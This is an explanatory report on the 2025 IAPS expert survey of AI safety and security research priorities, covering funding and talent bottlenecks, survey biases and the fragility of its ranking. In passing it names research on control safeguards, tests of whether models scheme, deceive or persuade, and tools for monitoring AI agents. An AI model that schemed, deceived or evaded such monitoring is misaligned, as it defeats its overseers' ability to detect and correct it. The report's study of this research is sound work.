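# What expert surveys report about bottlenecks in AI reliability and security research

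## What a research bottleneck is and how a survey can detect one

AI reliability and security research is technical work to make AI systems behave as intended and to protect them from theft, tampering and misuse. Many sources call it AI safety research. Part of it concerns how the systems behave. Researchers try to give models the goals their developers intended (alignment), look inside models to learn how they produce their outputs (interpretability), test for dangerous abilities, and build safeguards that should hold even if a model works against them (control). The rest is closer to ordinary computer security, but with higher stakes. Researchers try to prevent the theft of trained models, defend against inputs that attackers craft to make a model misbehave, and fix weaknesses in the infrastructure models run on.

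People who work in this field often say that shortages hold it back. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists three: too little money, too few skilled researchers, and uncertainty about which directions are worth the effort. Most of the evidence for such claims comes from asking people, so its quality depends a good deal on how the questions were worded and who answered them.

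### Who does the research and who pays for it

AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do some of this research, and university groups do some too. Non-profit organisations matter more here than in most technical fields. Redwood Research, for example, developed much of the early work on control, and METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities. Governments have also set up institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

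AI companies pay for their own teams. Much of the other funding comes from philanthropy, where Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. These sums are larger than its spending on research itself because they include fieldbuilding, which means training and supporting people who might enter the field.

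Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists twelve further funders. The largest are the OpenAI Foundation, with an expected $250 million in 2026, and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, with $200 million. Many of these figures are best guesses and some of the money is listed twice, but however they are interpreted, Coefficient Giving supplies about half of the total. Whether a researcher experiences a shortage of money therefore depends largely on what Coefficient Giving thinks deserves a grant.

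Governments and companies also pay into joint funds. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools over £27 million, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences among its backers. A single non-profit may draw on several of these sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters of the research group FAR.AI.

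### Three kinds of constraint

A bottleneck is the input that would add most to research progress if it increased while the other inputs stayed the same. Economists who study growth in poor countries use the term "binding constraint" for much the same idea (Vargas 2015, *Identifying Binding Constraints to Growth*). The definition depends on marginal value, which is the extra progress that the next unit of money or labour adds, rather than average value, which is total progress divided by all the units spent so far. The two can differ enormously. For example, a field that used its first $100 million very well may have little use for the next million.

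Research is funding-constrained when good projects and capable people lack money, and talent-constrained when money is available but people able to do, lead or supervise the work are not. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difference with two ten-person organisations. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable to hire. The other has under $1 million, can barely cover its current costs, and has had to turn away several suitable applicants. Another obstacle is prioritisation uncertainty, where nobody knows which research directions would reduce risk most for a given effort. Money and people may then both be plentiful but still go to the wrong research.

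Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Several of the surveys of AI safety leaders come from this movement, as does much of the vocabulary of "talent gaps", which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours promoted from 2015.

80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* defines a cause as short of a type of talent if adding one paid worker of that type would create much more progress than adding funding equal to that worker's salary. This test compares the marginal progress from each, as the definition of a bottleneck requires.

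A talent shortage can be partly a shortage of money, since an organisation with enough money could raise salaries until people came. But this can be expensive. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* gives the example of an employer with ten equally paid staff who raises pay by 10 percent to attract an eleventh. The employer has to raise everyone's pay to be fair to existing staff, so the new hire costs about twice the old salary. Higher salaries also can't quickly increase the number of people with a skill that takes years to learn.

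The same article retracts much of the earlier vocabulary. It argues that fields are rarely short of talent in general but lack particular skills, such as running a small non-profit or doing machine-learning research that opens a new direction. Constraints are also a matter of degree. An organisation can lack both money and a certain kind of hire, or have enough of both but lack management capacity or a good plan.

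### An example with forty supervisors

Suppose that every research project needs $250,000 and one experienced supervisor, and that the field has 40 supervisors. The field can then run one project for every $250,000 in its budget, up to a maximum of 40.

| Budget | Projects the money would cover | Projects that run | Gain from another $250,000 | Gain from another supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
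| $5 million | 20 | 20 | 1 project | none |
| $10 million | 40 | 40 | none | none |
| $20 million | 80 | 40 | none | 1 project |

With $5 million, money is the limit, and 20 supervisors have nothing to supervise. With $20 million, supervisors are the limit, and half the budget goes unspent. A donor who looked only at the average in the second case would see one project for every $500,000 and might well give more, although more money would fund no additional projects. At exactly $10 million, adding money or supervisors alone doesn't help, but adding both does, so asking about one input at a time would reveal no bottleneck.

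Now suppose that only a quarter of the projects fall in useful areas. Of 40 projects, 10 are useful. If better knowledge of where to work raised the share to a half, 20 would be useful, with the same people and the same money. Under the $20 million budget, doubling the number of supervisors would achieve exactly as much. With only $5 million the same improvement in choice lifts the number of useful projects from 5 to 10, so knowing where to work is worth more the more projects there are to steer. (All this assumes that an area stays equally useful however many projects crowd into it, which real areas won't.)

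The example also shows how quickly a bottleneck can move. One gift of $15 million takes the field from the first row of the table to the last, so a survey from the month before the gift would mislead the next donor. Something similar seems to have happened in the effective altruism movement. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalls that around 2012 the movement had interested people and hardly any money. Large funders entered from 2014, and 80,000 Hours describes a spike in demand for certain positions that exceeded the supply of people. A few years later, some positions that had been hard to fill drew so many good applicants that employers could not distinguish among the best of them.

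The three constraints can also overlap. In 2015, 80,000 Hours knew of some donors who wanted to fund AI safety researchers but saw too few of them, and others who held back because they doubted that the research could make progress at all. A researcher turned down by the second group would have seen this as a lack of funding, although the cause was the funders' prioritisation uncertainty.

### What each form of question can show

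The ideal survey question would follow the definition by asking how much more the field would achieve with a little more money, and how much more with a few more people, if everything else stayed the same. Survey authors seldom ask this and instead use several other kinds of question, each of which misses something different.

On an agreement scale, respondents state how far they agree with a sentence such as "lack of funding slows progress in my area". Their answers show whether they consider something an obstacle, but not whether it is the bottleneck, since a person can consistently agree that money, people and direction are all lacking. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* also warns of acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with any statement. This bias is stronger among less informed respondents, so specialists may be less prone to it. *A classification of response scale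 characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, cites several studies in which scales worded in terms of the thing being measured ("how good or bad is your health?") performed better than agreement scales.

Economists have long studied a similar question, because the World Bank asks managers around the world to rate the obstacles their firms face. In January 2008, an electricity crisis struck South Africa while the Bank was interviewing managers there. *Are Managers' Perceptions of Constraints to Growth Reliable?* (Clarke 2010) compares the answers given before and after the crisis began. The share of managers who called power a serious constraint rose from 11 to 49 percent, but their ratings of taxation, finance and regulation also got worse, although the crisis had nothing to do with those. Their general pessimism had affected how they rated specific obstacles. The relative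 order of the other obstacles hardly changed, which suggests that the order of obstacles within one survey is more reliable than their severity ratings, and that comparing those ratings between years is risky. Clarke also points out that electricity had not been among the managers' main concerns before the crisis, even though the crisis was no surprise, which suggests that people report the constraint they feel now and may miss one that is about to bind.

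*Where Are the Real Bottlenecks?* (Carlin, Schaffer and Seabright, 2007) offers a more favourable interpretation of such ratings. It treats a manager's answer as the shadow cost of a constraint, which is roughly how much the firm would gain if the constraint were slightly relaxed. In the $20 million case above, the shadow cost is high for the lack of supervisors and zero for the lack of money. The answers are then evidence about bottlenecks, but they depend on the respondent's own position as well as the state of the field. A well-funded laboratory and a new non-profit can therefore give opposite answers that are both correct.

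Asking respondents to rank problems, or to name the biggest one, makes them compare problems with each other, which agreement scales do not. But a ranking does not show how much worse one problem is than another. A respondent who is slightly shorter of money than of people gives the same ranking as one who is about to close for lack of funds. Rankings are also hard to combine, because it is unclear whether a problem that one person puts first and another seventh is larger than one that both put third. In the South African data, the two methods gave similar but not identical lists. Crime and electricity led both, while access to finance came third as "biggest problem" and fourth, behind corruption, by the share of managers who rated it a major or very severe obstacle.

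Respondents answer an open question in their own words, so they can name obstacles that the survey's designers never thought of, but they also leave out many that they would have endorsed on a list. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked one group of voters an open question about which issue had mattered most to them, and 35 percent named the economy. In another group, which could choose from five listed issues or add their own, 58 percent chose it. The number of experts who volunteer "funding" is therefore a poor estimate of how many think funding is a problem. Question order also affects the results, because respondents tend to answer an open question with items from a list they have just rated.

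Trade-off questions come closest to the definition of a bottleneck. 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an "especially good researcher". The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two professors named figures in the millions. These answers are weak evidence that people are scarcer than money, because nearly every laboratory would pay a lot for an especially good researcher, whatever its finances. They do not measure well the value of the next person a laboratory could realistically recruit. The amounts are also hypothetical, since nobody had to give up the money. A variant asks leaders what they would pay to keep a recent hire. 80,000 Hours concedes that a high figure there does not make hiring the top priority, because hiring someone new involves costs, delays and risks that keeping a current employee does not.

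In interviews, a researcher can ask for the details behind an answer, such as how long a post stayed vacant, how many candidates failed and at what, or which grant application a funder rejected. Asking is often the only way to tell a real shortage of people from low pay or a badly run search. The drawbacks are that samples are small and that people are more inclined to agree and to present themselves well when an interviewer is present.

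Survey answers are stronger evidence when someone checks them against behaviour. In *The Real Effects of Financial Constraints*, Campello, Graham and Harvey (2009) asked 1,050 finance chiefs whether their firms were short of credit during the 2008 crisis, then compared the answers with the firms' spending plans. The firms that reported a shortage planned deeper cuts. Plans are still self-reports, but they are harder to slant than opinions. For AI reliability and security research, the equivalent check would use records of grants, vacancies and applications.

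### Who answers

The response rate is the share of invited people who reply. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and 53 replied, about one in ten. They cite a 15 percent rate for an earlier, larger survey of AI experts. A low rate doesn't distort the results if those who reply resemble those who don't. The risk is a selection effect, which distorts the results when the people invited, or those who answer, differ from the group the survey is taken to describe.

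Nonresponse bias is easy to underestimate. For example, a survey might invite 500 researchers, of whom 150, or 30 percent, think money is the main limit. If this group cares more about the subject and replies at a rate of 16 percent, while the rest reply at 8 percent, the survey gets 24 answers from the first group and 28 from the second. As a result, 46 percent of respondents would say money is the main limit. The overall response rate would be about 10 percent, and no one could detect the bias from the data.

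Selection can also happen before anyone sends an invitation. Clarke borrows an analogy from the economists Hausmann and Velasco, in which a traveller who asks the animals of the Sahara about life in the desert will meet camels but no hippos, because hippos could not live there. In the $5 million example, a survey of the people who lead the 20 running projects would find that all of them have grants. The 20 idle supervisors, who are the evidence for a funding constraint, may have taken other jobs and dropped off the mailing list. Evidence of a talent constraint can be missing in the same way, because a survey cannot reach organisations that were never founded for lack of someone to lead them.

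Small samples also add random error. Even if 53 people were drawn at random from a large field, a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and most expert surveys don't sample at random. Averages of only a few ratings are even less reliable. If four people rate something from 1 to 5 and one changes a 5 to a 3, the mean drops by half a point, which can be enough to reorder a list.

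## The 2025 survey of 53 specialists: what it shows about bottlenecks

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues mainly ranks research areas. IAPS advises US policymakers on AI, and the survey was meant to help funders decide which technical problems to fund. Its evidence on bottlenecks is secondary and comes from a rating scale about money, optional comments, and the authors' interpretation of both.

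### The list of areas and the people who answered

The researchers based their initial list of research areas on a 2024 review of open problems in the safety of large language models. They discussed it with about 15 experts in October and November 2024 and tested the questionnaire on a small group in December. The final list had 105 areas in 20 categories, ranging from formal verification to data-centre security. All are technical, and most concern a model or its immediate surroundings. The researchers deliberately left out policy and governance, so a respondent who thought weak regulation was the main problem could say so only in a comment.

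To find respondents, the survey team collected example papers for each area and invited their first authors, along with some co-authors and others found through literature searches and expert advice. The team sent the first 470 invitations on 21 December 2024 and three reminders in January. On 22 February it invited 45 more people from categories that had drawn few answers. When the survey closed on 4 March 2025, 53 people had rated at least one area. The report gives the response rate as 10.6 percent, although 53 out of 515 is 10.3 percent. The true rate is uncertain either way, because the team thinks some recipients may have forwarded the survey to people it had not invited.

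Of the 53 respondents, 43 answered questions about themselves. About half were academics, including PhD students, and over a quarter did research in industry. Only one worked mainly for a government. Machine learning or computer science was the field of 84 percent, and public policy of 7 percent. The survey did not record whether respondents had recently applied for a grant, tried to hire someone, or given money away. This is a limitation, because a person's view of what is scarce depends a good deal on which of these they have been doing.

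Recruiting through published papers also favours people who had enough money, supervision and computing power to publish. The survey may therefore miss some of the best evidence for both funding and talent constraints, and there is no way to tell which it misses more.

Respondents chose which categories to answer. The introduction asked them to pick one or more that matched their expertise and told them to expect about ten minutes for each. A category contained three to seven areas, and respondents could skip any they didn't know. Together they made 546 assessments, or about ten each, which is roughly two categories per person. (The report also prints a mean of 5.2, which is the number of assessments per area.)

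This design meant that people mostly rated work they understood, but it also spread the answers unevenly across areas. One area drew 16 respondents, while 29 drew too few for the survey to report a score. Those 29 include every area in fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. The survey therefore has very little evidence about what holds back research in a quarter of its categories.

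### Money, skills and uncertainty as a premise

The report names the three familiar bottlenecks (funding, skills and uncertainty) in its section on motivation, before any results. It says there that progress "has been limited by several bottlenecks" and that funding has grown but remains "inadequate relative to the scale and urgency of the problem". It cites no source for its claims about any of the three.

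The survey's eight authors assumed that money, skills and uncertainty about research directions are bottlenecks. These assumptions led them to run the survey, which they designed to reduce the uncertainty about directions. They did not ask the 53 respondents whether the three bottlenecks exist, or to rank them. Citing the survey as showing that experts see these as the main bottlenecks therefore attributes the authors' view to the respondents.

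The assumptions may well be true, but they would not show which constraint is limiting research. Funding can be too small for the scale of a problem even when more money would achieve nothing, as in the earlier example where 40 supervisors limited the field to 40 projects.

The answers give some indirect support to the claim about uncertainty. Respondents agreed closely on the ratings of some areas, such as the monitoring of AI agents, and disagreed widely on others, such as data-centre security. Such disagreement would be expected if experts didn't know where effort would do most good. However, experts can also disagree when each of them is quite sure, and the survey didn't measure how confident they were. The survey also doesn't show that disagreement slows research. A field in which researchers pursue competing ideas may progress faster than one in which everybody agrees on the wrong idea.

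### What the open questions asked

After each category, respondents could answer any or none of three open questions. One was about missing areas, and the other two let them describe what holds research back. Under "key obstacles", they could list the "major obstacles (technical, organizational, or regulatory)" they saw as "the main barriers to progress in this area". In the other, they could state "the single most impactful challenge in this area that could benefit from further funding".

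The wording probably affected the answers. The three kinds of obstacle in brackets do not explicitly include a lack of money or skilled people. A researcher who could not get a grant might have called this an organisational obstacle, or assumed that the question was about something else. Respondents had also just rated a series of technical problems, which makes them more likely to have named a technical problem as the main obstacle. Both effects would tend to reduce the number of people who mentioned funding or staff.

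The question about the most impactful challenge has the opposite problem. Respondents were asked only where further funding would help, which assumes that it would. A respondent who thought the area had plenty of money but nobody to lead the work could say so only by rejecting the question. The answers can therefore identify problems that respondents would like funded, but they cannot show that a lack of funding is the bottleneck.

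Respondents also read in the introduction that the survey would help guide funders, from philanthropic organisations to government agencies, and a note on methods mentioned "future advocacy for funding and research priorities". Many respondents worked in the areas they were rating, so they had a reason to report that money would do a lot of good there. Anonymity doesn't remove this incentive, because a high rating could benefit everyone in a research area.

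There is no direct evidence that respondents exaggerated, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether people favoured their own areas. They suggest that a future survey should record each respondent's expertise and include it in the analysis. Until then, it seems reasonable to discount the enthusiasm for more funding somewhat.

### Five comments about funding for top talent

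The report gives only one count of respondents who named a particular bottleneck. Of the 31 respondents who prioritised work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote in their comments that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent. The report applies this label to eight of its ten highest-ranked areas, which include tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, forecasts of what larger models will be able to do, and tools for monitoring AI agents.

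Five out of 31 is 16 percent, which is best read as a minimum because respondents had to raise the subject themselves. The other 26 may have named something else, agreed but written about another problem, or left the box empty. The report doesn't give the number of them who wrote anything about obstacles, or who named a shortage of computing power, poor access to models, or a lack of good ideas. Readers therefore can't tell whether funding for talent was the most common complaint or just the one the report counted. It is also unclear what a respondent had to do to count as having "prioritized" an area.

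The authors conclude from this count and the high ratings that research on dangerous capabilities is "undercapitalized relative to its importance". The ratings suggest that respondents would welcome more money. But the survey didn't collect figures on current spending, and five comments are too few to make up for that.

The five comments are also hard to classify, because a lack of funding for top talent involves both money and people. Suppose a non-profit that tests AI models wants to hire two senior researchers but can't. Its director might write exactly the same comment in any of the following situations:

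- Two suitable people have applied and would accept the usual salary, but the non-profit has no grant to pay them. This is a plain funding constraint, and a grant would solve it.
- The suitable people work at an AI company for three times what the non-profit pays. A larger grant could attract them, but each hire would be expensive. If they already work on safety at the company, the field as a whole might gain little from the move.
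- Hardly anyone can do the work, and those who can are happy where they are. A larger grant would then mostly push up salaries. This is a talent constraint, even though the director experiences it as a lack of money.

The best response differs in each case. A funder might make more grants, allow higher salaries, or pay to train people who could do the job in a few years. To choose among these, the funder would need to know whether anyone suitable had applied, what salary they wanted, and where they would otherwise have worked. The five short comments don't include any of this information.

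### What the tractability ratings suggest about money

The most useful evidence on funding comes from a question that doesn't mention bottlenecks. For each area, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on its underlying challenges. This rating is the survey's measure of tractability.

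The statement is fairly close to a question about marginal value, because it concerns what extra money would achieve. If nobody could do the work or knew how to begin, $10 million could hardly bring measurable progress within two years. Respondents who agree with the statement must therefore think that enough people and ideas are available to use the money, or that the money would attract them quickly.

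Of the 76 areas with enough ratings to report, 17 averaged at least 4, which corresponds to "agree". Nine averaged below 3, on the side of disagreement, and the other 50 fell in between. Some of the high averages come from only three or four people. Others come from more, such as the 4.25 average from 16 people for the search for hidden capabilities in models and the 4.20 average from 15 people for work on evaluation methods. In these areas, respondents generally thought money would help now, which is evidence against a severe shortage of people.

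It is weaker evidence that money is the bottleneck, because the survey had no matching question about people, such as whether ten more experienced researchers would bring significant progress on the current budget. Respondents might have agreed with that too, perhaps more strongly.

The size of the investment also matters. The report cites a 2025 call for proposals in which Coefficient Giving planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas, just under $2 million per area. Ten million dollars is about five times as much. A respondent could agree that $10 million would make a difference and still expect little from a single grant of $500,000. Another might think the first $2 million would do nearly all the good.

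Respondents also rated each area separately, so the ratings cannot be added up. Giving $10 million to each of the 17 areas with high scores would cost $170 million over two years. Several of these areas involve testing AI models for dangerous abilities and would presumably recruit from the same small group of people. Even if $10 million would bring significant progress in any one area, funding all 17 at once might not bring significant progress in every area.

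A high tractability score doesn't show that an area is worth funding. Retrieval-augmented pre-training, which grounds models in verified information during training, scored 3.75 for tractability but only 2.60 for importance. Respondents thought money would advance this work but doubted that success would do much to prevent severe harm.

Low scores are harder to interpret because different beliefs can produce the same score. Access control and interface hardening, which means protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from copying, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. Only four people rated it. They may have thought that $10 million was too little, that two years was too short, or that too few engineers know both computer security and machine learning. Or they may have doubted that outside money would help, since AI companies control the systems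 and can pay to protect them.

The survey report suggests that important areas with lower tractability scores probably need larger, multi-year programmes. This seems plausible for supply-chain security, which involves a lot of hardware and software from different manufacturers. It is less obvious for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. That area scored 3.25, and the main difficulty could just as easily be that nobody has a good enough idea, in which case ten times the money might achieve little more.

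A follow-up question about why respondents disagreed would have helped a great deal. The authors seem to recognise this, since they recommend further studies of the reasons behind the ratings and the barriers experts perceive in each area.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a strong signal to funders of broad optimism about research they could support. But respondents could easily produce this result while being unenthusiastic about most of the areas they rated. Someone who rated ten areas, with a 30 percent chance of giving each one high marks on both questions, would have a 97 percent chance of rating at least one that highly. Among 53 such people, we would expect 51 or 52 to do so. The result counts against the view that there is nothing worth funding, but it doesn't show that respondents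 thought the field as a whole was short of money.

### Which recommendations rest on the answers

The report makes recommendations, mainly to the US government, on funding, talent, access to models and coordination. The survey supports some of them much better than others.

| Recommendation | Support from respondents | What the authors did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Fund tests of dangerous capabilities and research on interacting AI agents within two years | High ratings for importance and tractability, many of them from three to seven people | How much money these areas already receive |
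| Fund larger and longer programmes in AI security | High ratings for importance, with lower ratings for tractability | Whether a larger sum or a longer period would work |
| Encourage private investment through tax incentives, subsidies and official lists of priorities | The ranking could help to fill such lists | Whether investors would respond |
| Tell funders where the gaps are | The ranking suggests where to look | Whether funders are unaware of the gaps |
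| Expand scholarships and routes for foreign researchers | Five comments about funding for top talent | Whether skilled people are scarce |
| Give outside researchers cheaper and earlier access to advanced models | One comment quoted in the report's discussion | Whether poor access slows research |

The paper's advice on direct funding has the strongest basis. It recommends that Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation consider funding the most promising areas, and notes that $10 million is a modest sum for a government. The ratings support funding these areas fairly directly, but they do not show that the government should pay rather than a philanthropist or a company.

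The short-term list recommends funding "scalable oversight tools", but the survey's category for scalable oversight did not score especially well. This category covers ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. None of its five areas averaged more than 3.67 for tractability or ranked higher than 32nd overall. The recommendation may refer to the monitoring of AI agents, which ranked fourth but belongs to a different category. A funder who took the recommendation literally could end up supporting quite different work from what respondents favoured.

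The case for larger security programmes depends more on the authors' judgement. They describe these areas as important but not tractable at a small scale. One of their examples is confidential computing, which protects a model while it is running. It scored 3.43 for tractability, above the neutral point of the scale, so respondents leaned slightly towards thinking that $10 million would help. For areas that scored lower, respondents doubted that this amount would bring significant progress, but they were not asked about $50 million or a five-year programme.

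The executive summary justifies talent programmes partly by saying that they address a "skills bottleneck". The survey did not measure this shortage, which comes from the motivation section. The five comments don't supply the missing evidence, because respondents who lack money to hire top researchers are asking for something different from scholarships, which might take many years to produce senior researchers. The authors also suggest that the government consider how to encourage the use of AI models to speed up reliability and security research in particular, a proposal that would not need more people.

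The recommendation on model access has a little support in the comments. One respondent, writing about forecasts of new capabilities, suggested funding to help independent researchers and academic laboratories work with the most advanced models. The paper proposes doing this partly through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power, data and models. Access could well be a bottleneck in addition to the usual ones of money, skills and uncertainty, since even a well-funded team with a clear plan can't study a model that a company won't let it use. But the survey doesn't show how common the problem is.

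The paper words much of this cautiously. It says that underinvestment "may" result from a lack of specialists, and that missing research "may" reflect poor access to models. The summary table, which lists the recommendations beside short statements of their rationale, drops most of this caution.

### How IAPS used the results, and whether there is a later edition

IAPS soon cited the survey in its advice on the US government's 2025 plan for AI research and development, which proposed four research goals. Three correspond to areas that respondents considered important: better assessment of models, more secure supply chains and infrastructure, and research on interacting agents. The fourth, monitoring the AI capabilities of adversaries, does not correspond to any of the survey's 105 areas.

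In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025), one of the survey's authors, then called for a coordinated federal programme with similar priorities. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* says that the US government's AI Action Plan reflected IAPS's recommendations on research priorities. This is IAPS's own account of its influence and doesn't single out the survey, but it shows that IAPS was campaigning for the kind of spending the survey was supposed to assess.

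*Expert Survey* raised the possibility of a "live" survey that would be kept up to date, and invited readers to help explore whether it was feasible. No such edition seems to have appeared, and the IAPS list of recent research, which runs into 2026, doesn't include one. The 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning lists an *Expert Survey* with "AI Safety & Security" in its title, but this is the same study by O'Brien and colleagues, with the same 53 respondents and 105 areas, not a second survey that confirms the first.

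The lack of an update matters because respondents rated the usefulness of additional money, which depends on how much was already available. Coefficient Giving's commitments to the field have grown sharply since the survey. Some areas where another $10 million looked useful may already have received it, and might now be short of people to fund.

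## The 2025 survey's ranking of research areas and how firm it is

O'Brien and colleagues ranked 76 research areas by promise score, which is an area's mean importance rating multiplied by its mean tractability rating. Funders will probably use this ranking more than any other part of the survey. For importance, respondents rated how much they agreed that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. For tractability, they rated what another $10 million over two years would achieve. Both scales run from 1 to 5, so the highest possible promise score is 25, and an area that everyone rated neutral on both questions would get 9.

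The researchers multiplied the two averages because they thought an area should do well on both questions to deserve priority. Multiplication penalises uneven ratings. Ratings of 4 and 4 give 16, while 5 and 3 give 15, although both pairs add up to 8. But the ratings measure how strongly people agree, not how large they expect the benefit to be. Someone who strongly agrees that solving a problem would reduce risk may expect a smaller reduction than someone who merely agrees. The scores can therefore put areas in a rough order, but an area that scored 20 isn't necessarily twice as good a use of money as one that scored 10.

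### The top and bottom of the list

| Rank | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether a model can scheme, deceive or persuade people, or recognise its own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
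| 4 | Tools for monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking and cyber-defence ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Most of this work would help people notice a danger rather than remove it. A test that shows a model can help someone build a weapon reduces risk only if the developer or a government acts on the result. Respondents were asked to rate importance by imagining the solutions in use, which assumes that someone would act. One respondent worried that better forecasts from the top-ranked area might also help developers build more capable models, cancelling out the safety benefit. The rating scales did not measure that kind of drawback.

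Research on how AI agents interact with each other also did well. All six areas in that category finished in the top 18.

The theory of deep learning ranked last. Its four areas, which cover mathematical explanations of why neural networks learn as well as they do, came 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th. The lowest, the study of how training algorithms search for settings that reduce a model's errors, scored 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability. Only three people rated each of these areas, but they had chosen the category as one that matched their expertise, and people don't usually play down the importance of their own field.

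Larger groups were also lukewarm about other theoretical work. Formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) came 54th and applications of control theory came 72nd, each rated by ten or eleven people. A question about measurable progress within two years is a poor fit for theory, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this problem for long-term research in general. But the two-year limit can't explain the low importance ratings for deep-learning theory, because the importance question had no time limit.

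### Important areas with low ranks, and areas with none

Access control had the widest gap between its importance and tractability ratings. Its average importance rating of 4.75 tied for third, but its average tractability rating of 2.75 lowered its promise score, the product of the two, to 13.06, which ranked 44th. If the researchers had added the two averages instead, it would have tied for 36th.

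Supply-chain integrity, which means checking that nobody has tampered with the hardware and software that models depend on, followed the same pattern. It scored 4.57 for importance and 3.00 for tractability, and ranked 41st. O'Brien and colleagues list nine areas with importance scores of at least 4 and much lower tractability, and six of them concern security. The executive summary's phrase "not tractable" is too strong for most of these areas, since only two had average tractability scores below the scale's neutral point.

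Twenty-nine areas have no rank only because two or fewer people answered one of the two questions about them, not because experts thought them unimportant. These areas include everything in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI systems can do AI research themselves. A funder therefore can't use the ranking to learn whether experts would put privacy research above or below, say, tests of hacking ability. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that were never rated because they were missing from the original list.

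### How easily the order could change

The top-ranked area has three importance ratings, all of them 5, and four tractability ratings, so at least one person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had given it a 3 for importance, the mean would have fallen to 4.50 and the promise score to 4.50 × 4.25 = 19.125, tying the area for fourth place with tests of hacking ability. A rating of 1 would have tied it for 14th.

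The ranking of the second-placed area, tests for help with weapons, is just as fragile. One more respondent who chose "neutral" on both questions would have cut its score from 20.22 to 17.00, which would also have tied it for 14th. The same answers would have lowered oversight of AI agents, which had nine ratings, by about 1.3 points and two places.

Small groups produce extreme averages more often than large ones, so areas with few ratings should appear at both ends of the list. The ranking roughly fits this pattern. Of the fourteen areas with ten or more importance ratings, only one is in the top ten and none are in the bottom four.

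O'Brien and colleagues don't give margins of error, but they do publish variances for 15 areas, which measure how widely the ratings spread. An approximate 95 percent interval for a mean is

mean ± t × √(variance ÷ number of ratings),

where t is a little above 2 for groups of this size. The area with the most ratings, the search for hidden capabilities in models, has a mean importance of 4.38, a variance of 0.38 and 16 ratings. Its margin of error is about 0.33 either way, so the interval runs from about 4.05 to 4.71. Verifiable architectures, which are AI designs that people could prove to be safe, have a mean of 3.92, a variance of 2.63 and 12 ratings. The margin there is about 1.03, and the interval runs from just below neutral to almost the top of the scale.

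The promise score is more uncertain because it combines the errors in two averages. If these errors are independent, the score for hidden capabilities, the area with the most data, is 18.59 plus or minus about 1.75. That range includes the published score of every area from 2nd to 16th place. For verifiable architectures, the margin is about 5.5 points, and the range includes every score from 7th to 73rd place.

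These margins cover only random error, and they assume the respondents were a random sample of experts, which they weren't. The formula is also unreliable for very small groups. It gives the top area's importance score a margin of zero because all three ratings were the same.

Health researchers have studied how many experts a ranking like this needs. In a method developed by the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), experts score a long list of research ideas against several criteria. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, repeatedly drew random samples from 91 experts who had scored 205 ideas about newborn health. With samples of 15 experts, the sample's top 20 typically shared 12 ideas with the full group's top 20. The overlap rose to 15 ideas with about 55 experts and hardly improved after that. Chance alone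 would produce an overlap of about two. The order of the whole list was nearly stable with 45 experts.

The 2025 survey had 53 respondents, but each area received only about five assessments on average, whereas experts in the newborn health exercise were asked to score the whole list. Only three of the 76 ranked areas had at least 15 ratings on both questions, and 15 was the smallest sample that Yoshida and colleagues tried. The ranking's broad groupings may still be right, since even small samples of experts agreed far more often than chance would suggest, but its exact order is much less reliable.

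Future editions would be more useful if they showed this uncertainty next to the scores. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, a similar exercise with 42 experts, calculated 95 percent intervals for its scores.

### Where experts disagreed, and who did the rating

Because ratings are whole numbers, readers can sometimes work out the exact answers from a published mean and variance. All 16 respondents who rated the tractability of work on hidden capabilities must have given it a 4 or a 5. Respondents were split on whether $10 million would bring measurable progress on verifiable architectures. Five of the 12 strongly agreed, three strongly disagreed, and only three chose "neutral" or "agree", so the average of 3.33 does not reflect widespread mild optimism.

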